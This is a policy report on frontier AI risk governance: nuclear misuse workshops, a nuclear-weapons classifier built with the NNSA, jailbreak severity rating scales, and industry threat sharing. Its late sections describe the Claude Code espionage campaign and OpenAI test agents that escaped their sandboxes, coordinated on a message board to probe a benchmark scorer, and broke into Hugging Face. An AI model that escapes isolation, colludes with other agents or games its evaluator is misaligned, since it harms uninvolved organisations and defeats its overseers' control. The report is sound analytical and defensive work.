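The nuclear experts consistently ranked two outcomes as the most severe: theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity potentially usable in a device, and sabotage that causes a large release of radiation from a facility, seriously harming people and the environment. To illustrate the scale of the second, Case Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, whose radiation effects are still significant nearly 40 years later.

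Nuclear facilities try to prevent both outcomes with "defence in depth", several independent layers of protection, so that getting past one is not enough. Under a "graded approach", the most dangerous material gets the strictest protection. Some measures detect intruders, and others delay them to give guards time to respond. Operators also restrict details of their layouts, transport schedules and security systems, which makes an attack harder to plan. The Forum's concern about AI mostly relates to this last kind of protection.

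The experts identified three abilities that could in theory weaken it:

- combining large amounts of public information to find weaknesses in a facility
- helping to plan a complex attack
- deceiving staff or manipulating systems, for example with convincing false messages

Case Lackner and Kara report that most of the discussion of risk centred on the first. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public, and much information about it is available through regulators and the courts. The Forum suggests that this openness was less risky when people had to request documents and read them by hand. The papers didn't need to be secret when they were too numerous and technical for most attackers to use, but a model that can read them all removes that obstacle.

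Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and preparing, and carrying out the plan. The participating experts generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two stages. At the highest-risk facilities, someone would probably still have to be physically present to complete the attack. The experts also expected AI to make familiar kinds of attack easier rather than to create new ones.

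Some workshop participants doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also search large amounts of data. The workshops couldn't settle this because they collected opinions and measured nothing. The nuclear documents contain nothing comparable to the laboratory trial with novices or the simulated cyberattacks, so their list of abilities is best treated as hypotheses from experts in the field.

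### Facilities before models

If access to material is the main obstacle, making a model refuse every question about nuclear physics might do little to prevent a theft. The Forum concludes that it may be better to focus "most heavily" on testing and strengthening the physical and cyber security of nuclear facilities, rather than on the abilities of AI models. In biology, a novice's main obstacle may instead be a lack of knowledge and skill, which a model could help to supply.

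This conclusion is convenient for an association of AI companies, as was the Forum's support for DNA screening. But Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote for the people who would have to do the extra work, also expect the responsibility to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear side, and their reasons are good. As in biology, open-weight models and less careful developers limit what safeguards can achieve. Nuclear facilities are also too varied and secretive for an AI company to anticipate every way of misusing a model against them.

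Anthropic's priorities are at least consistent with the finding. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers four categories of catastrophic risk that the company considers especially important. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, and none is about nuclear weapons.

Still, the distinction between access and knowledge is less clear than the Forum's conclusion suggests. Physical access depends partly on the kind of information about a facility that the experts expect models to piece together. Security managers therefore need to know what an intruder with a current model could work out. Case Lackner and Kara similarly say that nuclear specialists need a realistic understanding of AI's abilities. Testing models would help with that even if the results never affected release decisions.

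The Forum describes three ways to limit what models can put together. Developers could remove certain information from a model's training data or use classifiers to flag suspicious requests. The nuclear industry and its regulators could also publish less. The Forum acknowledges that filtering training data is still unproven, and filtering would presumably do little if the model could find the same documents online. Publishing less would affect open-weight models too, but it would make it harder for people living near a nuclear plant to check whether it is safe. Case Lackner and Kara think governments may need to reconsider how much openness is appropriate. They also want AI developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive parts of a facility.

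Both groups of experts repeatedly told the Forum that the nuclear risks resemble those to other critical infrastructure. Some of the Forum's work on cyberattacks should therefore apply here, and a test on a simulated industrial network may be more informative than a quiz on nuclear physics.

None of this is a shared threat model yet. The Forum has named two outcomes and three abilities, but it hasn't specified types of attacker, written scenarios or proposed a threshold. It lists shared threat models as future work, along with tests that don't require classified information. Some of that work may never become public, because the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* requires the same kind of expert review before publication as the biology one. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings at which nobody would be quoted by name, so both sides could share sensitive information. Those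 meetings would probably produce better scenarios, but outsiders would have little chance to check them.

### A classifier built with the government

Anthropic already had another source of nuclear expertise in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The partnership began in early 2024 (Anthropic has given both February and April as the start). That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

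As Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment. They used what they learned to list signs that a conversation might be about weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

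The partners then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic started with example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic improved it, and they repeated the process.

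Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 with a headline accuracy of 96%, the figure also reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, because the missed queries made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts but only 3.8% of the total. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%.

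Even a low false-alarm rate matters when real threats are rare. If users had a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 harmless conversations and catch about 95 dangerous ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events there. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts without knowing it was running. Catching them is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many real attempts the classifier would miss.

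Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection, quoted in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Her argument is strong against the idea of a chatbot giving away a classified design, but weaker against the danger the workshops described, in which a model draws useful conclusions from public documents. It isn't clear that the classifier addresses that danger, though. Anthropic built it to recognise questions about weapons development, and someone studying a facility's security might never mention weapons.

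### What each kind of partner can offer

Unlike a workshop, the NNSA could test the model against classified knowledge, decide which warning signs were safe to share, and tell Anthropic whether the classifier's labels were right. This produced a working safeguard for the subject the Vienna group had to avoid. But the workshops had a broader membership, did not depend on one government's view of the threat, and gave facility operators advice that a classifier can't provide.

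Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Forum so that other companies could build similar tools with the NNSA. The Forum's January update links to an account of the classifier but doesn't mention any other company that has adopted it.

The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance from its tests, so the company can learn that its model is worrying without learning exactly why. Because Anthropic does not publish the results, the public has to trust both partners.

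The arrangement also depends on good relations with the government. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute did not involve the classifier. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Anthropic had relied entirely on partners to assess nuclear risk.

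## A common scale for rating safeguard failures

After a February dispute with the government over how officials could use its models, Anthropic had a second in June 2026 over a safeguard. Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and a US Commerce Department order took Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline for about two and a half weeks. Fable 5 returned around the start of July, the week before Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) appeared.

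There was no agreed way to rate how serious the jailbreak was. The order treated it as serious enough to withdraw two models from every customer, while Anthropic argued afterwards that jailbreaks range from trivial to very dangerous. That July, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating their severity, and in November the Frontier Model Forum published a similar one for the whole industry.

### What the dispute was about

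The case for the order is simple. Anthropic had released a model with strong hacking abilities and relied on safeguards to keep attackers from using them. If a jailbreak got past those safeguards, officials could not easily tell from outside how much else it would unlock. A government can also reverse a suspension, but it cannot reverse a successful attack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes the suspension to export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the jailbreak as "alleged" and narrow, but argues that even a narrow one is dangerous in a high-risk field.

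When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it wanted to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. It thought Fable 5 should be free to find flaws that many models could already find, because defenders gain more from knowing what to repair than attackers gain from the same report. It added that the US government had long favoured responsible disclosure of new flaws.

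The design of the safeguards makes failures harder to judge. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that can be legitimate, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network. They should allow many low-risk requests and all plainly defensive ones, such as help with installing updates. But Anthropic built in a "safety margin", larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets past them may therefore get help with ransomware or just an answer that Anthropic would have preferred to give anyway.

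If the Amazon researchers' technique unlocked only abilities that other models also had, the order deprived defenders of a useful tool for very little benefit. If it unlocked the abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold, a short suspension was proportionate. With a common scale, both sides would have known which evidence they needed, although the scale could not have supplied it.

Earlier measures did not do this. Companies often report how many jailbreak attempts succeed. In one Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which Kumari describes in *Explained*, classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 prompts still worked, and the percentage doesn't show whether any of them produced anything dangerous.

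There were severity scales too, but each measured something different. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a security vendor, gives a score out of ten:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *S* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of AI vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and *F* the average fidelity of the results. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95. The formula is good at showing how widespread a weakness is, but a technique that worked perfectly everywhere would score ten even if every answer it produced were already in a public manual.

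### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. The company whose researchers had reported the jailbreak therefore helped write the rules for judging future ones. According to Resilient Cyber, the scale was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

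The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one (3 × 3 × 3). A developer with one critical jailbreak and a dozen low ones should then fix the critical one first.

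Assessors score four things:

- capability gain, or how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets, tasks and types of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

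Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills. For capability gain, Anthropic asks whether the model's output would help an expert in cyberattacks or only a novice, and for ease of weaponisation, it asks how skilled the user must be at handling AI models. A technique might greatly help an experienced criminal but be so awkward that only an AI specialist could use it.

Capability gain also depends on how reliable the model's answers are. If a jailbroken model gives 20 answers and only one works, the attacker needs enough expertise to recognise it. The draft rates the capability gain lower in such cases, because the attacker is still supplying the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The novices in the laboratory trial had similar trouble with bad advice from models.

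If capability gain is zero, assessors record CJS-0 without scoring the other factors. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the technique has already produced something severe, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer cannot fix the problem soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unsolved one.

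The one-way rule should make it harder for a company to play down an inconvenient result. But it applies only after the initial scoring, so a company that wanted a lower level could still score leniently at first.

### The Forum's Version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum had released its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats by 9 November 2026, when Kumari described it. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Anthropic very probably did, since its head of public affairs, Sarah Heck, thanked "the security experts across member companies who put this together" in a statement that accompanied the release. Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed.

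The four categories are almost the same as in the draft, but each now has a score from zero to three. The table gives the two ends of each scale, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

| Category | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity |
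| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The Frontier Model Forum calls its method "tiered". According to Tom's Hardware, the categories fall into two groups, severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use). Assessors combine the two into a final rating from low to critical. A large capability gain also keeps the rating from falling very far even if the technique is hard to find, and a small gain keeps it from rising very far even if everyone has the technique.

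The ceiling is the most important change from the draft. In Anthropic's version, a capability gain of zero ended the scoring, but any gain above zero went into the total. A jailbreak that helped attackers only slightly could recover much of the lost score by being broad, easy and public, which the Forum's rule limits.

The Forum also changed what the top score for capability gain means. The draft's top score was four, for output at the level of a human expert, or substantial help to experts, with severe consequences if misused. The Forum's top score is three, and it is based on comparing the jailbroken model with the same model without its safeguards. Testers can check this more easily, because a developer usually has an unrestricted version to compare with. But the bottom of the scale depends on what other tools can do, while the top depends on what the model itself can do. For a weak model,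 a complete failure of the safeguards could therefore qualify as both zero and three, since the unrestricted model might be no better than tools that criminals already use. Zero is the sensible score in that case, given the scale's purpose, but a framework meant for many companies should include that rule explicitly.

### Which failure to fix first

Suppose a developer learns of two jailbreaks on the same day and can fix just one this week. Only their scores matter in this example.

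| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 9 | 8 |

Anybody can find Jailbreak A, and a novice can use it to get the model's help with several unrelated kinds of attack. Screenshots would spread quickly, and the developer would want to fix it fast. But attackers can already get everything it unlocks elsewhere, in a form at least as good. Jailbreak B is just as broad and just as easy to use, and it gives attackers abilities they could not get from other tools. It attracts no attention because one tester found it at great expense and reported it privately.

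Adding up the scores would put A first. The Forum's rule puts B first, because A's capability gain of zero keeps it at the bottom whatever its other scores. Anthropic's draft gives the same order, since A would be CJS-0. This order is right because fixing A would spare the developer some embarrassment but barely hinder attackers. B's low score for discovery means the developer has some time to fix it, though perhaps not much, because a single leak could raise that score from zero to three overnight.

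Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum still wants developers to deal with jailbreaks that score zero, through their usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity methods. It gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak gains them nothing unless the model does it better than the sellers do.

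Capability gain dominates because the other three categories only determine how many people can use an advantage and for how many purposes. Without an advantage, those categories matter little. Multiplying the scores would express this better than adding them, because a zero for capability gain would make the total zero. The Forum's ceiling has a similar effect and keeps the arithmetic simple.

A serious objection, though, is that a jailbreak may only make familiar attacks faster and cheaper, as AI did in the attacks that the NCSC reported. A rater who thinks of capability gain as access to new techniques would give such a jailbreak a zero, and the ceiling would then hide a real danger, whereas a rater who counts speed and cost would score it higher. Anthropic's draft partly supports the second reading because it gives credit for speeding up experts' work, but it would help if the Forum settled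 the point.

A technique's rating on the scale also doesn't depend on what the model is connected to. According to Kumari, Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak alone. The same technique could be harmless in a chatbot and damaging in an AI agent with access to a company's customer records. A company that uses such an agent would therefore need its own assessment as well as the developer's rating.

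### Ratings go out of date

Capability gain depends on what attackers could do without the jailbreak, and that changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model discover the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbreak led a current model to make the same discovery, the gain would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

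A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix this week, because a developer shouldn't spend its time withholding something that anyone can download. But it can mislead people who use the ratings to measure progress. Suppose a company reports ten high-rated jailbreaks in 2026 and two in 2028. Its safeguards may have improved, or they may be just as weak as before, while freely available models have caught up with what the safeguards were protecting. In the second case, the company's figures would look better even though the world had become more dangerous.

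Ratings mostly drift downward, because useful tools rarely disappear once they are public. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind the leading models, a jailbreak that deserves a three today could deserve a much lower rating within a year. The rating scale therefore also has the problem of risk creep.

A developer could reduce the confusion by publishing the date of each rating and the tools it used for comparison. It could also rescore old jailbreaks every year against both the original baseline and the current one. The first score would show whether its safeguards had improved, and the second which jailbreaks still needed urgent attention. CVSS avoids much of this difficulty because its base score describes features of a software flaw that should stay the same over time.

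### Who does the rating

The Frontier Model Forum has not yet shown that different assessors agree on ratings. It also plans to test whether the ratings correspond to meaningful differences in risk, which is a separate question, since assessors could agree and still be wrong.

If two assessors agreed 80% of the time in each of the four categories, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four scores only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Their final ratings would match more often, because different sets of scores can lead to the same rating. Disagreements about capability gain affect the rating most. If one assessor gave Jailbreak A a one for capability gain instead of a zero, it would no longer be at the bottom of the scale, and its high scores in the other categories would begin to count.

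Capability gain is probably also the hardest category to score. Assessors have to know what attackers can already do, and according to Tom's Hardware the comparison includes what is for sale on the black market, which nobody has a complete list of. A company with a good threat-intelligence team might give a lower score than another company would, because it knows of a criminal tool the other has never seen.

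A model's developer will often rate its safeguard failures, because it knows the model best and has the unrestricted version. It also has the most to lose from a high rating, particularly now that a reported jailbreak has led to a government order. Outside researchers can use the scale too, and can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. They may favour higher ratings, since more severe findings are better for their reputations. If both sides published their scores, readers could at least see where they disagreed, but publishing the reasons for a high capability-gain score might draw attackers to the technique.

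Anthropic's draft gives a technique a zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The lower score is accurate because confidentiality reduces the danger, but it also gives a company an incentive to improve its own rating by persuading a researcher to stay quiet. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum bases its zero on the cost and access needed to find the technique, which are harder for a company to influence.

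Anthropic wanted the scale to give developers and officials consistent terms for discussing a jailbreak, and drafted it with feedback from the government. The Frontier Model Forum lists policymakers among the people its version should help, but names no government that has agreed to use it. The Forum presents the ratings as a way to prioritize repairs, not as a rule for when to take a model offline, so the Commerce Department and Anthropic could both have rated the June jailbreak "high" and still disagreed about the suspension.

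Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing what frontier models can do. The results could help officials judge how much an attacker would gain if all of a model's safeguards failed. They would still need to know how many of those abilities a particular jailbreak had unlocked.

The scale is still a proposal. Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum advises against relying on Version 1.0 during the comment period, which runs until 21 December 2026.

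Version 1.0 also covers only cyber threats, but some jailbreaks are universal, meaning they consistently defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. One of the AI Frontiers article's writers had found tens to hundreds of these in two of four frontier models. The Forum's scale would rate such a jailbreak by what it let hackers do, even if the greater danger was help with a biological weapon.

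The scale would be difficult to extend to biology because capability gain is harder to measure there, though the questions about scope, deployment and discovery would carry over fairly easily. In cybersecurity, a developer can run a jailbroken model against a simulated network and compare the result with existing tools within days. The closest equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial with novices, which takes months. A developer rating a new jailbreak could not wait that long, so it would have to rely on written tests and expert judgement.

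## Sharing threats and incidents between companies

A severity rating only helps other companies if they hear about the jailbreak. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a private channel for such warnings since March 2025, when they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Before that, the Forum arranged notifications case by case. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions two cases in which the Forum alerted researchers at other companies, one about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and one about OpenAI's threat reports.

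### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models and their safeguards, including jailbreaks. The second is "threats", meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model, and the people behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with CBRN weapons, hack computers or act autonomously. Information about capabilities is the most useful for a threat model, because if one company finds that its new model can get a novice past a bottleneck, its rivals' next models may be able to as well.

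The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its announcement and later updates don't explain how a warning reaches other members, whether recipients learn who sent it, or how quickly a member should share urgent information. Since sharing is voluntary, a member can presumably withhold anything it doesn't want to disclose.

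According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use shared information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may build a test from it or train a filter on it, but may not use it in a sales pitch. The rule is presumably harder to apply to information about capabilities. An explanation of how a model became dangerously good at chemistry could also show a competitor how to make its own model better at chemistry, and the competitor's engineers can't forget what they have read.

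Safety and commercial interests overlap most clearly in adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum to detect it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Detection matters for safety because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the copy also takes customers from the original's developer.

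Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies are unsure how much antitrust law lets them share, even about distillation. They could ask the US authorities for an opinion, but Just Security points out that an answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat.

### The first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had "successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask.

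The update gives no numbers and describes no cases, so readers can't tell whether the companies shared two warnings or two thousand. It also doesn't say whether all six companies contributed, how long warnings took to arrive, or which safeguards changed as a result. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but it doesn't explain why the Forum left out the totals.

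### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May 2026 brief distinguishes between incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, which people often confuse. Suppose a developer discovers that a customer is using its model to attack water companies. Incident response would be closing the account, finding out what happened and helping the victims. Incident reporting would be notifying a government authority, usually because the law requires it. Information sharing would be telling other developers what to look for, which the Forum describes as continuous, reciprocal and dependent on trust.

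The Forum mainly warns that companies would share less with their rivals if telling them about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. It also warns that vague definitions would lead to too many trivial reports, that short deadlines would make reports unreliable, and that officials may be unable to act on the reports they receive. It therefore wants mandatory reporting to cover precisely defined serious events, and thinks near misses and early warning signs should generally be reported through voluntary channels.

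One would expect an industry body to favour narrow legal duties, and the brief also proposes that companies subject to the reporting duty help write the definitions. Its argument about trust is still sound. But voluntary sharing of near misses works only if companies recognise them and choose to share them, and the brief offers no way for outsiders to check that they do.

Meserole, the Forum's executive director, took similar ideas to Congress three weeks later. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, and to value useful information over volume. He also wanted the legal guidance on antitrust and export controls described earlier. He said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but his preference for existing channels comes close to doing so, since the Forum runs one of them.

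His testimony contains some evidence that the existing channels were not enough. He argued that the hacking abilities of the latest models followed a trend visible for nearly two years and should not have surprised anyone, but said policymakers had been relatively unaware of that trend. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to do so under the agreement.

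### A state-linked espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them.

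Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, perhaps four to six times in each campaign. The model's results included passwords that didn't work and supposed secrets that were already public, so the operators had to check them.

With a threat model built around novices, testers assess whether an AI model could supply skills that an attacker lacks. These attackers were well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the model mostly saved them labour. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets, though time spent checking false claims would reduce that number. A trial with novices would miss this gain. To measure it, testers would have to give expert teams a fixed number of days and compare how many simulated networks they could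 compromise with and without the model.

The campaign also falls between the Forum's two shared cyber thresholds. The attackers were not novices, and the attack was not fully autonomous because people approved its main steps. Some companies' own wording would cover it, such as OpenAI's reference to removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks. But an analyst using only the two shared thresholds could conclude that a model involved in a real attack on government agencies had crossed neither.

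Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks like this one. The case doesn't establish that, since the operators had built their own system for directing the model and knew enough to check its work. However, Meserole told Congress that some low-skilled criminals had profitably developed and sold AI-generated ransomware. The threat model should therefore include both novices and the expert attackers whom most of the members' thresholds omit.

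The campaign is also a good argument for sharing between companies, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and people whose accounts it closed could try another company's model. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and "industry partners", and it published its findings about two months after detecting the attack. It doesn't say whether it used the Forum's channel, and the Forum's February update doesn't mention the campaign.

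### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from beginning to end.

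OpenAI had given the agents a legitimate task, a difficult cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and they had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they used the board to exchange discoveries.

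METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly, but their written reasoning showed they expected the scorer to reject those answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part.

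OpenAI had plenty of warning before the attack. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were, and testing resumed. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It discovered on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers, and said so publicly a day later.

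The Forum would leave early signs like the late-May observation to voluntary sharing. If OpenAI had shared it, other developers could have checked their own test environments. OpenAI's account doesn't mention telling them, and the warning hadn't reached the right people inside the company. A legal duty to report near misses might not have helped either, because someone would first have had to recognize the observation as a near miss.

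METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is narrow. It is based on three people's work at OpenAI over a total of six days, and it covers the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of why it missed the warnings. Forlini also notes that the company's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, so readers can't judge how much the prompt encouraged them to persist.

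### A threat model with no attacker

Most of the methods in the Forum's misuse work barely apply to this case. No malicious person was involved, so there was no uplift to measure. An identity check would have found only OpenAI's own researchers. The harm also came before release, while many safeguards in a frontier AI framework apply at release. The Forum lists autonomous behaviour as a separate domain, but its cyber thresholds mainly concern what a model could do for an attacker or at an attacker's command.

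Testing for misuse contributed to the danger, because testers often remove a model's refusals and give it a lot of computing time. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. Testers can't leave all those protections on without understating what an attacker might achieve, so they need separate protections around the test, such as stronger isolation and a monitor that can stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

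The agents' cooperation also poses a problem for the usual tests. Hundreds of them pooled their discoveries and computing power, so testing one agent alone would have underestimated what the group could do.

Malicious users still matter, and OpenAI warns that others may deliberately use similar abilities as they become more widely available. A complete threat model would allow for different sources of an agent's goal, because a criminal, a government or the model's own training could each lead a capable agent to attack the same network.

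The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have revised its shared documents in response to either case. On 10 September 2026, its publications list still showed the original dates for its risk taxonomy (June 2025) and cyber report (February 2026), and included no document about either incident. The cyber report gave state-backed groups little attention, even though it came out after the espionage campaign. The members may have updated private versions.

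OpenAI has changed its own rules more visibly. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. When a severe alert arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Who is left out

The Forum's exchange includes only its six members, and Just Security observes that none of them is a startup or a smaller company. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Hugging Face, the victim, was also outside the exchange, so even perfect sharing among members would not have helped it unless someone also contacted it.

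The exclusion of most open-weight developers may do the most harm. A company that runs its model on its own computers can improve its filters the same day it receives a warning, but a developer that has released its weights can't recall the copies, so it needs the warning before release. Members have reasons to hesitate, though, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and some developers of open models are suspected of the copying that the Forum's members are trying to detect.

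The usual argument for secrecy, that open disclosure would help attackers, is convincing for a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw but much less so for other information. An outside developer could learn what to test from a warning that models have begun to help with a certain kind of task. The warning would not have to explain how to get that help, although it might draw some attention to the danger. Totals and response times would help an attacker very little. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of their incidents within about two months of discovering them, and evidently judged that defenders would gain more than attackers.

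Publicity can also help a company discover its own mistakes. Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone at OpenAI knew their company was involved, and OpenAI's investigators connected an alert of theirs to the attack four days later. They would probably have taken longer if Hugging Face had kept the attack private.

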